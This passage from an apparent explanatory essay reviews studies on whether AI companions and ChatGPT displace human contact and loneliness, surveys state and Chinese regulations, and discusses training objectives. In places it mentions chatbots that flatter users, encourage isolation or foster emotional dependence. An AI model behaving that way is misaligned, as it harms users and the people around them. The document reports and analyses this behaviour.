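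The three comparison groups were people who posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar systems, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI. The researchers matched 1,984 of the Replika users with people in these groups who had written in similar ways and about as often, then compared how each group's posts changed. This removes fixed differences between the groups, such as any constant tendency for Replika users to be gloomier, as long as the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

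Software classified the posts. Relative to the comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts that expressed loneliness rose by between 63% and 106%. These percentages are large because such posts were rare. The difference estimated by regression was only about half a percentage point. Posts with signs of suicidal thinking rose by between 28% and 52%. Replika users also wrote more about relationships and other people, which could be a good sign. Other results depended on the comparison group. For instance, Replika users' posting frequency rose relative to the voice-assistant group but fell relative to the other two.

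Most of the gap in loneliness seems to have opened because the comparison groups improved. Yuan and colleagues report an average change of 0.03 for the Replika users, almost no change, and between −0.30 and −0.47 for the three comparison groups. If those groups show what would have happened without Replika, its users missed out on an improvement. But it is odd that three such different groups all became less lonely, and their improvement might have more to do with how the researchers selected or matched them than with not using Replika.

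Using a person's first post about Replika as the starting date causes further problems. They may have started using it long before that post, so the year "before" can include months of companionship. The year "after" includes posts in the Replika forums, where loneliness and relationships are common subjects, so a person could write more about loneliness without being any lonelier. Replika also abruptly removed its erotic role-play feature in early 2023, near the start of the period studied. This distressed many users, and some may have posted for the first time to complain.

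The software also misclassified about 10% of test posts, and because few posts are about loneliness, its false positives could outnumber its correct flags. If one post in a hundred expressed loneliness and the error rate were the same for all posts, the software would wrongly flag about 11 posts for every one it flagged correctly. Such errors should largely cancel out when two groups write about the same things, but Replika users had just started writing about a new subject, so they may not cancel out here.

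Posts can reveal changes in what people choose to tell strangers, and they may capture despair that someone would hide in a survey. But even perfect classification of the posts would not show how users spent their evenings, such as whether they had dinner with friends. The results also cover only people who like to write about their companion online. These people are in touch with other users, unlike someone who chats alone and tells nobody.

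### Practice and withdrawal

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 people who used companions such as Replika and Character.AI. One man kept running out of things to say to a friend, so he found the fictional character most like her and practised what he wanted to tell her. "It did help to get my thoughts in order," he said. Others used chatbots to rehearse conversations that made them anxious in person, and became more confident. Supporters of AI companions hope for this kind of positive spillover, but the researchers did not check whether participants' conversations with people improved.

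By contrast, one young woman no longer saw much need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put people first, but usually ended up alone in bed chatting with Replika. She was married or had a partner, according to the participants' background details, so having someone close did not prevent her from withdrawing. Another interviewee's family and friends complained about how much he used chatbots, which suggests that they were somewhat worse off because of it.

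These accounts show that both practice and withdrawal happen, sometimes with the same product, but they give little evidence of which is more common. The researchers recruited active users from online companion groups, so they would have missed anyone who had practised with a chatbot for a month, made friends and deleted the app. They would also have missed people too withdrawn to volunteer for a video interview.

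### Isolated and well-connected users

The average effect could hide opposite effects on different people. The early internet, for example, made extraverts less lonely and introverts lonelier. *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, argues that this is happening again. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, who wrote the paper, think people with strong social ties tend to use companions to support their existing relationships, for instance by rehearsing a difficult conversation, while isolated people are more likely to use them in place of human company. The researchers fear that isolated users will then get less practice with people and gradually lose their social skills.

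The paper is a framework based on other people's studies and does not claim to have established cause and effect. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, is one of the most relevant of those studies. It is a one-time survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by most of the Stanford-led team that ran the year-long study. The two studies probably share many participants, so they should not count as independent evidence.

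The survey supports the first half of the argument. About 12% of users said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say this, by roughly three percentage points per standard deviation. They also told chatbots more about themselves. These differences are modest, and plenty of people with friends also used Character.AI for company.

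Those who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than other users. The gap was 0.48 points on the seven-point scale when comparing people who used chatbots with equal intensity, and 0.22 points when comparing people with equally large social circles instead. More intense use went with higher wellbeing among users with other motives (about 0.30 points per standard deviation) but was unrelated to wellbeing among those seeking companionship. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy users may get into the habit of turning to chatbots instead of people, but acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely both to want a companion and to use one heavily.

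The second half of the argument, the September paper's prediction that companions do more harm to isolated people, has much less support. Companionship use was linked to lower wellbeing by about the same amount whether people had many close contacts or few. That estimate was imprecise, and the gap in wellbeing among people with few close contacts could be more than twice the average or less than half of it.

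Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), by contrast, reports that intense chatbot use went with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks. But the figures in the paper imply that, if anything, intense users with small networks were better off than less intense users with small networks. With one SD more intensity, the implied wellbeing was 0.36 points higher for someone with a small network, 0.25 for someone with an average one and 0.14 for someone with a large one (taking small and large to mean one SD below and above average).

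Zhang and colleagues take the same pattern as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship, since having more friends went with a smaller gain in wellbeing among intense users than among others. The pattern could equally mean that chatbots partly make up for a lack of friends. Both readings are uncertain because the intensity score includes pride in using chatbots, and people who are proud of what they do may be happier anyway.

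Isolated people would probably have fared badly without a chatbot too. In the survey, having one standard deviation fewer close contacts was associated with 0.49 points lower wellbeing, more than twice the 0.22-point gap for companionship use. If an isolated person talks to Character.AI every night and is unhappy, the unhappiness may come mostly from isolation. Adjusting for the number of close contacts removes some of this effect, but it doesn't distinguish a person with three friends nearby from one whose three friends have just moved away.

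SmarterArticles also cites a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. Ninety per cent of the students were lonely, and 30 students said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. SmarterArticles treats this as evidence of substitution, because Replika was giving many of them support that no person was giving. If so, the diversion ratio for human contact would have been close to zero, and the benefit for those 30 students may have been enormous. The trial in which severely lonely Chinese students became less lonely with Replika is further reason to doubt that isolated users always do worse.

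Well-connected users have more time with other people to lose to a chatbot, but each minute of contact may matter more to isolated users. For example, a widower who stops answering his only friend's calls loses more than a student who skips one party in five.

Isolated users also have fewer chances to gain from a positive spillover, because a companion's encouragement to call someone helps most when the user has someone to call. The man who rehearsed with a fictional character already had a friend to talk to afterwards. Another interviewee in the study by Yuan and colleagues said his chatbot had advised him to look for more people, "but then there was no one with me".

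## Taking ChatGPT away for two weeks

People in the year-long studies chose how much to use a chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026, Dora Zhao and colleagues paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Zhao explained the choice in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*: companionship is a small part of what people do with these assistants, and trials that give people a chatbot show only the effects of starting to use one.

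### How the trial worked

The team screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, and use Chrome as their main browser. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users, as in the Facebook experiments. Of the 1,250 who qualified, 625 took part.

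The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for 14 days, for $80, and 319 people, the control group, to give it up for one day, for $5.71. The control group's day without AI was meant to make it harder for participants to guess the aim of the study and slant their answers, and to keep dropout similar in the two groups.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, which includes those on a phone. It could not detect the use of other assistants' phone apps, so the team relied on participants to report it. Among those who finished, about 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the control group kept off AI for as long as they had agreed.

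Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected. The trial therefore tests AI assistants rather than AI companions. It can show whether AI displaces human contact even when people mostly use it for other things.

### What changed

Participants answered short daily surveys about their mood, work and social contact, and longer surveys before, during and after the break. The table compares how the two groups changed, in standard deviations (SD).

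| Outcome | Two-week group compared with control group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after AI use resumed | −0.16 | Yes |
| In-person interactions, from the longer surveys | +0.18 | Yes |
| Interactions each day, from the daily surveys | +0.15 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
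| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Mood and general wellbeing did not clearly change either. The fall in loneliness was small, putting the average person in the two-week group at about the 46th percentile of the control group. The team designed the trial to reliably detect a difference of 0.30 SD. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than that, but the reported p-value still implies that the fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD.

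Zhao and colleagues also departed from their preregistered analysis, which would have compared the first survey with the last. They instead used every survey in between. They report that the original method gave estimates of similar size and direction, so the change probably did not create the result.

The finding on time spent socialising is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a significant increase, but the average difference over the two weeks had a p-value of 0.077. If giving up AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The growth of the gap, about 0.024 SD a day, did meet that threshold, and it implies a rise from roughly zero at the start to about 0.3 SD at the end.

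The gap could have grown because people need a few days to arrange to see each other. It could also have grown because the control group, with less money at stake, got tired of the daily surveys sooner and answered less carefully.

Working time hardly changed when people lost access to ChatGPT, though the trial could have missed a small increase. If AI had been helping their social lives by saving them time at work, taking it away should have lengthened the working day and left less time for friends.

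### Asking a person instead

At the end of the two weeks, people who had given up AI described in their own words how their social interactions had changed. The researchers used a language model to sort the answers by theme. The most common answer was little or no change, at 42.3%, closely followed by improvement, at 41.5%. Another 8.8% described a change for the worse or mixed effects.

In 18.8% of answers, people said they had sought more contact, for example by spending longer in conversations. In 7.7%, from about 20 people, they said they had turned to someone for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes, and others went to colleagues for ideas. A further 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. These answers came only from the two-week group, and asking people about change encourages them to find some, so the control group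 might have reported improvements too.

Studies of companionship tend to miss that asking for help, even with a recipe, is a form of contact. A woman who rings her father to ask how long to cook a shoulder of lamb may also hear that his knee is bad, and he gets a call from his daughter. If she asks ChatGPT instead, she gets only the cooking time, and her father misses the call, which is a loss to a third party. But a colleague who is interrupted all morning may be glad to have fewer questions.

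The human contact lost this way can exceed the time spent with the AI. Suppose ChatGPT takes two minutes to answer a question that would have started a ten-minute conversation with a colleague. Both minutes replace human contact, so the diversion ratio is 1. The other eight minutes go to something else, and under the accounting rule they count as a spillover of −4 minutes per minute of use. The total change in human contact is (−4 − 1) × 2 = −10 minutes.

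This may help explain which participants benefited most. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had held their ChatGPT accounts longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. If AI displaced contact mainly by taking up time, the people who used it longest each day should have gained most from giving it up. Perhaps the number of questions people ask ChatGPT matters more than the minutes they spend on it, and they gradually lose the habit of asking each other.

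That explanation goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers did not assign account age. Early users of ChatGPT may differ from later ones in other ways, such as having fewer colleagues nearby. Participants also estimated their own daily minutes, and poor estimates could hide a real link.

FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* describes a survey of more than 22,000 employees, in which 74% of regular AI users said they now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. Almost half said spontaneous conversations at work had become less frequent. The survey came from MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests and cognitive training. It can't show how much contact was lost, since a worker who redirects one question a month could still be among the 74%.

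Fewer people report a change in their social lives as a whole. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026) polled 504 American adults. Of these, 47% said chatbots had made no difference to their sense of connection, 16% said it had become worse, 10% said it had become better, and the rest had never used one. But people may not notice the loss of a few short conversations, which is a reason to prefer a trial to a poll.

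### How far to trust the answers

Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. Those who spent two weeks without ChatGPT may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. Giving the control group a one-day break reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the control group did (a difference of 0.43 SD). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. The records vary a lot and leave out other assistants, so they don't prove the answers wrong. Still, people may have exaggerated how much their habits had changed, and they may have exaggerated changes in their social lives too.

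Participants who merely wanted to please the researchers would probably have said they felt happier as well as less lonely, so the lack of any clear change in mood is somewhat reassuring.

The records also make the lasting fall in loneliness harder to interpret. If people went back to using ChatGPT as before, its continued absence can't explain why they were still less lonely. They may have kept up contacts they had resumed during the break, in which case even a short break could have a lasting benefit. The increase from 0.10 to 0.16 SD is not good evidence that the benefit grew, because the two estimates have overlapping margins of error and come from different statistical models.

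Dropout was also uneven. About 86% of the two-week group completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74% of the control group, and 442 of the original 625 participants answered the follow-up. If the same sort of people left both groups, dropout is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the change in loneliness among those who left would have had to differ from everyone else's by almost 0.9 SD. But different sorts of people may have left each group. For instance, those who missed AI most may have given up on the two-week break, and the researchers could correct only for differences they had measured.

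OpenAI funded the payments to participants through a research grant. It had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does not make ChatGPT look good.

### Brief exchanges with acquaintances

Many of the people someone might ask for help are acquaintances, whom sociologists call weak ties. If conversations with them did little good, it would hardly matter that AI replaced some. In *Social Interactions and Well-Being*, Sandstrom and Dunn (2014) tested whether these conversations do good. Michigan Public (2023) describes one of their studies, in which more than 50 people carried two clickers for six days. They clicked one whenever they talked to someone close to them and the other whenever they talked to a stranger, an acquaintance or a colleague they didn't often work with.

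People were happier, and felt a greater sense of belonging, on days when they talked to more weak ties than usual. But cheerful people may talk more, so the pair also ran an experiment, reported in *Is Efficiency Overrated?* (2014). They asked some coffee-shop customers to smile, make eye contact and chat with the barista, and others to be as efficient as possible. Those who chatted were in a better mood afterwards. However, the groups had only 29 and 31 people, according to Sandstrom in *Talking to Strangers*, and the better mood may not have lasted long.

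*Social interactions and well-being*, Sandstrom's doctoral thesis, describes a longer experiment in which she asked people to talk to more weak ties each day for ten days. Their loneliness fell somewhat more than a control group's, with no broad change in happiness. Zhao and colleagues found much the same combination when people gave up AI, which makes it more plausible that small exchanges account for part of their result.

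In the researchers' own analysis, however, greater satisfaction with social interactions after one week accounted for about 0.05 SD of the later fall in loneliness, about twice as much as more time spent socialising did. This analysis was exploratory, and they had not randomly assigned either satisfaction or time. But the result fits the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, where satisfaction with human contact differed between groups but time spent on it did not.

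Research on weak ties over longer periods is mixed. Fiori, Huxhold and colleagues (2019), in *The Strength of Weaker Ties*, followed 802 Americans aged 40 and over and found that the number of weaker ties predicted changes in their mood better than the number of close ones. But Yen, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of Life and Multilevel Contact Network Structures Among Healthy Adults*, found in Taiwan that quality of life may be lower when weak ties make up a large share of someone's daily contacts. Both could be right, because an extra chat with a neighbour is probably good for someone who also sees close friends, but a poor replacement for seeing them.

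Very lonely people may benefit less from company of any kind. *Alone in a Crowd* reports that being around others went with higher wellbeing on average, but that this advantage disappeared when people felt very lonely. Taking AI away from isolated companion users might therefore help them less than it helped office workers with plenty of colleagues to ask.

### Adding personal conversations

A large French trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), comes closer to companion use. Half the participants were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Because the other half carried on as usual, this trial can show whether adding such conversations changes how much people see each other, unlike the trials that compared one chatbot with another or with word games.

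*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan for the study, proposed that talking to AI might either help people cope, and so strengthen their relationships, or partly replace other people. The results favoured the second possibility. Those told to talk to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the AI group spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

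One brief conversation a day takes too little time to displace many dinners, so most of the lost contact was probably a negative spillover. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or keep people dwelling on their problems, leaving them slightly less inclined to go out or call someone.

The effects could still be very small. The team planned a sample large enough to detect differences of about 0.06 SD, which is too small for anyone to notice in a friend. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own meals and meetings. The researchers told people to have these conversations, whereas Shi and colleagues found that people valued AI support more when they had chosen it. Someone who chooses to use a companion might do better, or might use it for much longer and lose more.

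### Volunteering, worship and voting

Television and faster broadband both reduced participation in organised groups in some places. Direct evidence on whether AI also reduces volunteering, club membership, religious attendance or voting is hard to find. Neither the American nor the French trial measured any of them.

Most research on chatbots and civic life studies them as tools for civic participation. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) had 331 people in Germany try a chatbot that explained parties' policies. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025) examined how residents saw a chatbot for city services, and *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) examined who would be willing to join public discussions that use AI. A voting-advice chatbot might raise turnout while another use of AI keeps people away from party meetings, and none of these studies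 would detect the second effect.

Some people take civic and religious questions to AI. In the survey covered by Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 26% of companion users had used it to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, and 11% to explore whom or what to vote for. Other people remain much more important for politics. In a May 2026 survey of 1,892 voters, described by caucusai in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 62% expected to learn about candidates from friends, family or colleagues, and 15% from a chatbot.

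*A third of Christians trust spiritual advice from AI* (Blair, 2026) reports that about a third of practising American Christians think spiritual advice from AI is as good as a pastor's. Practising Christians were more likely to think so than other people, so this belief has evidently not stopped them from practising. The survey measured only what people think of the advice. Finding out whether they go to church less often after asking AI for it would require attendance records or repeated surveys of the same people.

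If asking for help is one of the main kinds of contact that AI displaces, groups that people join to learn something, such as a gardening club or a parents' group, may be most at risk, and a choir less so. A new father who asks ChatGPT about sleep has less reason to go to the parents' group, where he might have made friends.

National figures would probably not reveal such an effect yet. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24% of adults are daily users. If they volunteered as much as everyone else and then cut back by a tenth, the national average of seven minutes of volunteering a day would fall by about ten seconds. A trial would also have to be large to detect the effect, because only about one in twenty Americans volunteers on a given day. In the ChatGPT trial, that would be roughly 30 of the 625 people.

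## Laws that require break reminders or forbid designs meant to replace human company

Governments have tried reminders, time limits for minors, and rules about what AI companions may be designed to do. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, though only those in New York, California and Hawaii had taken effect. Most of the laws' provisions concern disclosure, suicide, the safety of minors and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. Only a few relate to how much time users have left for other people.

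### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to users there. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That definition could include a general assistant as well as an app like Replika. The law excludes customer service bots and most voice assistants and video game characters.

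An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them that they are talking to an AI. It must also remind them, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, to take a break. An earlier version of the bill, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required reminders every three hours for all users and barred companies from encouraging more use, but neither provision survived.

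From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred users to crisis services and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. The reports will not cover how long people chat. Anyone injured by a violation, including someone who isn't a user, can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a neglected friend would have to prove that a missing reminder caused a real injury, which seems nearly impossible.

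In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law for minors, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 following conversations with ChatGPT. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging breaks or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support. The daily limit is a total across one company's companion chatbots, so a teenager could spend two hours on one company's app and two more on a competitor's.

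Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its new duties begin on 1 July. Because the law deletes SB 243's rules for minors, California will apparently not require break reminders during those six months, although companies may well keep theirs.

### New York

New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025 and covers adults as well as minors. AGORA's text of *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice when a conversation begins, though this is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The notice need not mention taking a break. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

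The state legislator Alex Bores argued that people may know a companion is an AI and still respond to it as if it were human, and that a reminder interrupts them as they become attached (BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025)). He may be right, but in De Freitas's 15-minute experiment, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot still became less lonely, so a reminder may not make the chatbot much less appealing.

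Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), in October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It contains no time limit, but it bars companies from offering minors a chatbot that flatters them, implies that it has a personal relationship with them, or encourages them to isolate themselves. The rule on isolation comes closer to addressing displacement than a reminder does, but few chatbots would openly tell a teenager to avoid people, and a chatbot could displace friends simply by being easier to talk to.

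### China

China's national rules, the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but exempt work assistants and educational tools that don't offer such interaction. According to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), companies may not make replacing social interaction a goal of the service, or damage users' real relationships by pandering to them until they become emotionally dependent. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

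China's draft rules would have required a reminder to pause after two hours, as GMT8 Press (2025) reported. The final version requires only a reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours. Under the full text, this reminder applies to anyone who has used a companion continuously for two hours, although two English accounts, Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), describe it as meant for users who seem dependent. Dependent users must also be warned that they are talking to an AI.

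A ban on designing companions with the goal of replacing human company is hard to enforce, because a company can say that it aims to entertain people even if its companion may take up evenings they would have spent with friends. The rule on damaging relationships concerns effects, which matter more than goals, but a regulator would have to show that the companion's flattery caused the damage. The same measures encourage companies to provide companionship for older people. This is compatible with protecting human relationships if companions reach people who would otherwise be alone, but the rules include no test of whether they do.

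China's rules require large providers to assess how long people use their services and to report to regulators. California will not collect this information, which could show whether a few users account for most of the hours, but not what those hours replaced.

Neither the US Congress nor the European Union appears to have adopted a rule in 2026 on time spent with AI companions. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to make clear that a chatbot is an AI but does not limit how long people use it. Congress is "doing little to regulate AI", and President Trump has warned states not to regulate it themselves (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)).

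### How often users would see a reminder

Apptopia's estimate for Character.AI, the highest in the first section, was almost two and a half hours a day. Suppose a 16-year-old chats for that long, in one sitting or in five half-hour sessions.

| Rule | One sitting of 150 minutes | Five sessions of 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | No break reminder | No break reminder |
| California, Adam's Law | Chat stops after 60 minutes | Chat stops after the fourth session |
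| New York, 2025 law | One notice, at the start | One notice, at the start |
| China | One reminder, after two hours, plus any limit set in the app's mode for minors | No reminder, unless a limit in the mode for minors applies |

Even this heavy user would never see California's current break reminder. Only Adam's Law would certainly reduce the teenager's hours, and in the second case it would remove 30 minutes a day. If the teenager used the freed time as people did after leaving Facebook in 2020, about 23 of those minutes would go to other apps and seven to everything else, including friends.

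### Whether reminders and limits change behaviour

Online gambling companies have used pop-up reminders for years. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared two versions of a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive plays, using a sample of 800,000 gambling sessions for each. Of the players who saw a simple message, 0.67% stopped. The other version added that few people play for so long and that longer play does not improve the odds. This about doubled the share who stopped, to 1.39%, but almost everyone still kept playing.

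The study did not include players who saw no message, so some of those who stopped might have done so anyway. Gamblers who have played 1,000 times in a row are unusually hard to interrupt. Chatbot users may be easier to persuade, particularly late at night, but a reminder after three hours also mainly reaches people who have already ignored several reasons to stop.

Limits that people set for themselves have a larger effect. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. A random half could set daily time limits for each app, and these limits took effect the next day. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits cut their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Nobody paid them to set limits, so many evidently wanted to use their phones less than they did.

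The researchers also paid some participants to cut back for three weeks. These participants still used the apps less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. The researchers then fitted an economic model to all the results and estimated that 31% of social media use is caused by self-control problems and exceeds what people would choose for themselves in advance.

If the same share applied to companions, a person who chats for half an hour a day would spend about nine minutes more than they wanted. This is only a guess, because messages from a companion don't reach users the way posts from friends do. It also isn't a diversion ratio, because someone may chat longer than they intended on a night when nobody was free to see them, or exactly as long as they planned while a friend waits for a call.

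The experiment's results support tools that let adults choose their own limits, which none of the California, New York or Chinese rules requires. The results give weaker support to Adam's Law, under which the legislature sets the limit and a parent can change it, because a teenager who didn't choose the limit has more reason to get around it.

### When access disappears

Character.AI's restrictions went further than any of these time limits. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, they would have a daily limit that started at two hours and shrank. They could still make stories and videos with its characters. The change resembled a very large deactivation experiment, but without a control group or diaries. Nobody appears to have published good data on what those teenagers did instead.

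Some teenagers may have kept chatting. A People's Daily commentary, Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, claims that teenagers can easily bypass Chinese companies' restrictions on minors because the apps do not require proof of identity. Others may have moved to a general assistant, which could have changed what they talked about without giving them more time with people.

On the day China's Interim Measures took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features of their assistants, Doubao and Qianwen. Sixth Tone reports that several other chatbots then saw an influx of users from both. ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months to move their data to a sister app. Nobody counted the users who stopped using companions altogether, but for at least some users, the next best alternative to a companion was another companion. A rule that closes one service at a time may therefore free very little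 time for friends and family.

### Objections and replies

A limit on minutes treats every minute as equally harmful. A teenager who would otherwise watch videos alone gives up almost no human contact by using a companion, so the limit may remove some comfort without adding any company. Eichen and Leong expect Adam's Law to cover some general-purpose chatbots, so it may also count time spent on homework.

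Legislators can reply that companies can measure how long someone uses a companion but can't see what that person would otherwise have done. Parents often can, which is a good reason to let them change the limits. But the limits stay in place when no parent's account is linked to the child's. Some of the children affected will have parents who give them little attention, and these children may have the fewest people to talk to.

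*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that many chatbot bills copy methods that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Newsom shares part of this concern. When he vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, he wrote that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it. Adam's Law was the compromise, and even OpenAI supported it. When Newsom signed it along with other online safety laws, he justified acting by saying that parents "can't compete with the algorithms" (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

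Adults have a better claim than minors to be left alone. One notice every three hours is a small nuisance, but rules for minors can also affect adults. In California, a company that chooses not to check ages must apply the children's limits to everyone. New York's new law similarly requires companies to withhold the banned features until they have established that a user is an adult. An adult who will not show identification or have their face scanned could lose a companion that remembers past conversations.

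Losing an AI companion could be serious for an isolated adult. Regulators warn of dependence, and Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, told China News Weekly that emotional investment in companions can weaken people's ability to resolve conflicts and form deep relationships. But there is little evidence of such a decline, and taking away an isolated person's companion does not give them a friend. None of these laws funds alternatives, such as the ten-minute phone calls from trained callers that reduced loneliness.

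California's new limits will at least let researchers study what teenagers do with the time they would otherwise spend on AI companions. From July 2027, a 17-year-old will have a two-hour limit by default, while someone who has just turned 18 and proved it will not. Researchers could ask both groups to keep time diaries. Because turning 18 also changes people's lives in other ways, they could compare both groups with people of the same ages in a state without limits. They would need to include teenagers whose parents never linked an account, because those are the teenagers whose limit cannot be lifted.

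## What aligning a companion with its user's wellbeing would require

Companies train most chatbots partly on people's preferences. Raters compare possible replies and pick the one they like better, and training makes similar replies more likely. Companies can also keep whichever version brings users back most often. Neither signal measures what users give up to chat. If someone skips a friend's birthday dinner for a long chat they enjoy, the company sees a high rating and a long session, but not that the user missed the dinner.

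Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that this method works where people can judge a reply at once, as with code that either runs or doesn't. They argue that it fails for relationships and hard decisions, where telling people what they want to hear may not help them. They want every provider to offer an optional mode optimised for long-term wellbeing.

### Two objectives

A company that trains on approval tries to maximise

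approval = the sum of the user's ratings of each session

A company that took opportunity cost into account would aim for something more like

net benefit = (*U* − *V*) + *w* × *E*

Here *U* is the user's wellbeing over several months with the companion, and *V* is what it would have been if the user had spent that time in the best available way. *E* is the effect on other people, and *w* is the weight given to that effect, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the user's own wellbeing).

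In the invented example from the first section, an hour with the companion was worth 120 points to the user whatever it replaced. If ratings reflect that value, all four evenings get the same rating. But if *w* = 1 and the user's best alternative was the mix of friends and television that the companion replaced, the net benefit ranges from +20 points when the hour mostly replaced television to −140 when it mostly replaced friends. Training on ratings therefore cannot favour the first kind of evening over the second. It can only make the session more appealing, which may also make it longer.

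It is debatable how much weight the friends should get. When 20 of the 60 minutes came from time with friends, the user gained 20 points and the friends lost 40, so the net benefit is negative if the weight on the friends' loss, *w*, exceeds 0.5. Anderson and colleagues point out that current training mostly ignores effects on anyone but the user. But with a weight of 1, a companion might press its user to accept a dull invitation because the host would enjoy the company, even though adults are entitled to stay at home. It is easier to defend a more modest rule that a companion should never discourage its user from seeing people, and should otherwise let the user decide what they owe their friends.

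*V* is also hard to measure. A trial can show what people do without a companion, which may be worse than the best they could have done. If the control group watches television when they could be seeing friends, a companion could be better than television and still be worth less than *V*.

### A dial for seeking a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how people's reactions to a warm chatbot change over a month. A language model processes a conversation as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers, called a steering vector, that separates replies seeking a relationship from formal, impersonal ones. Adding the pattern to the model's internal activity makes the model joke, disclose things about "itself" and show interest in the user. Subtracting it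 makes the model more like a tool. The researchers could adjust the strength of these effects by changing how much of the pattern they added or subtracted.

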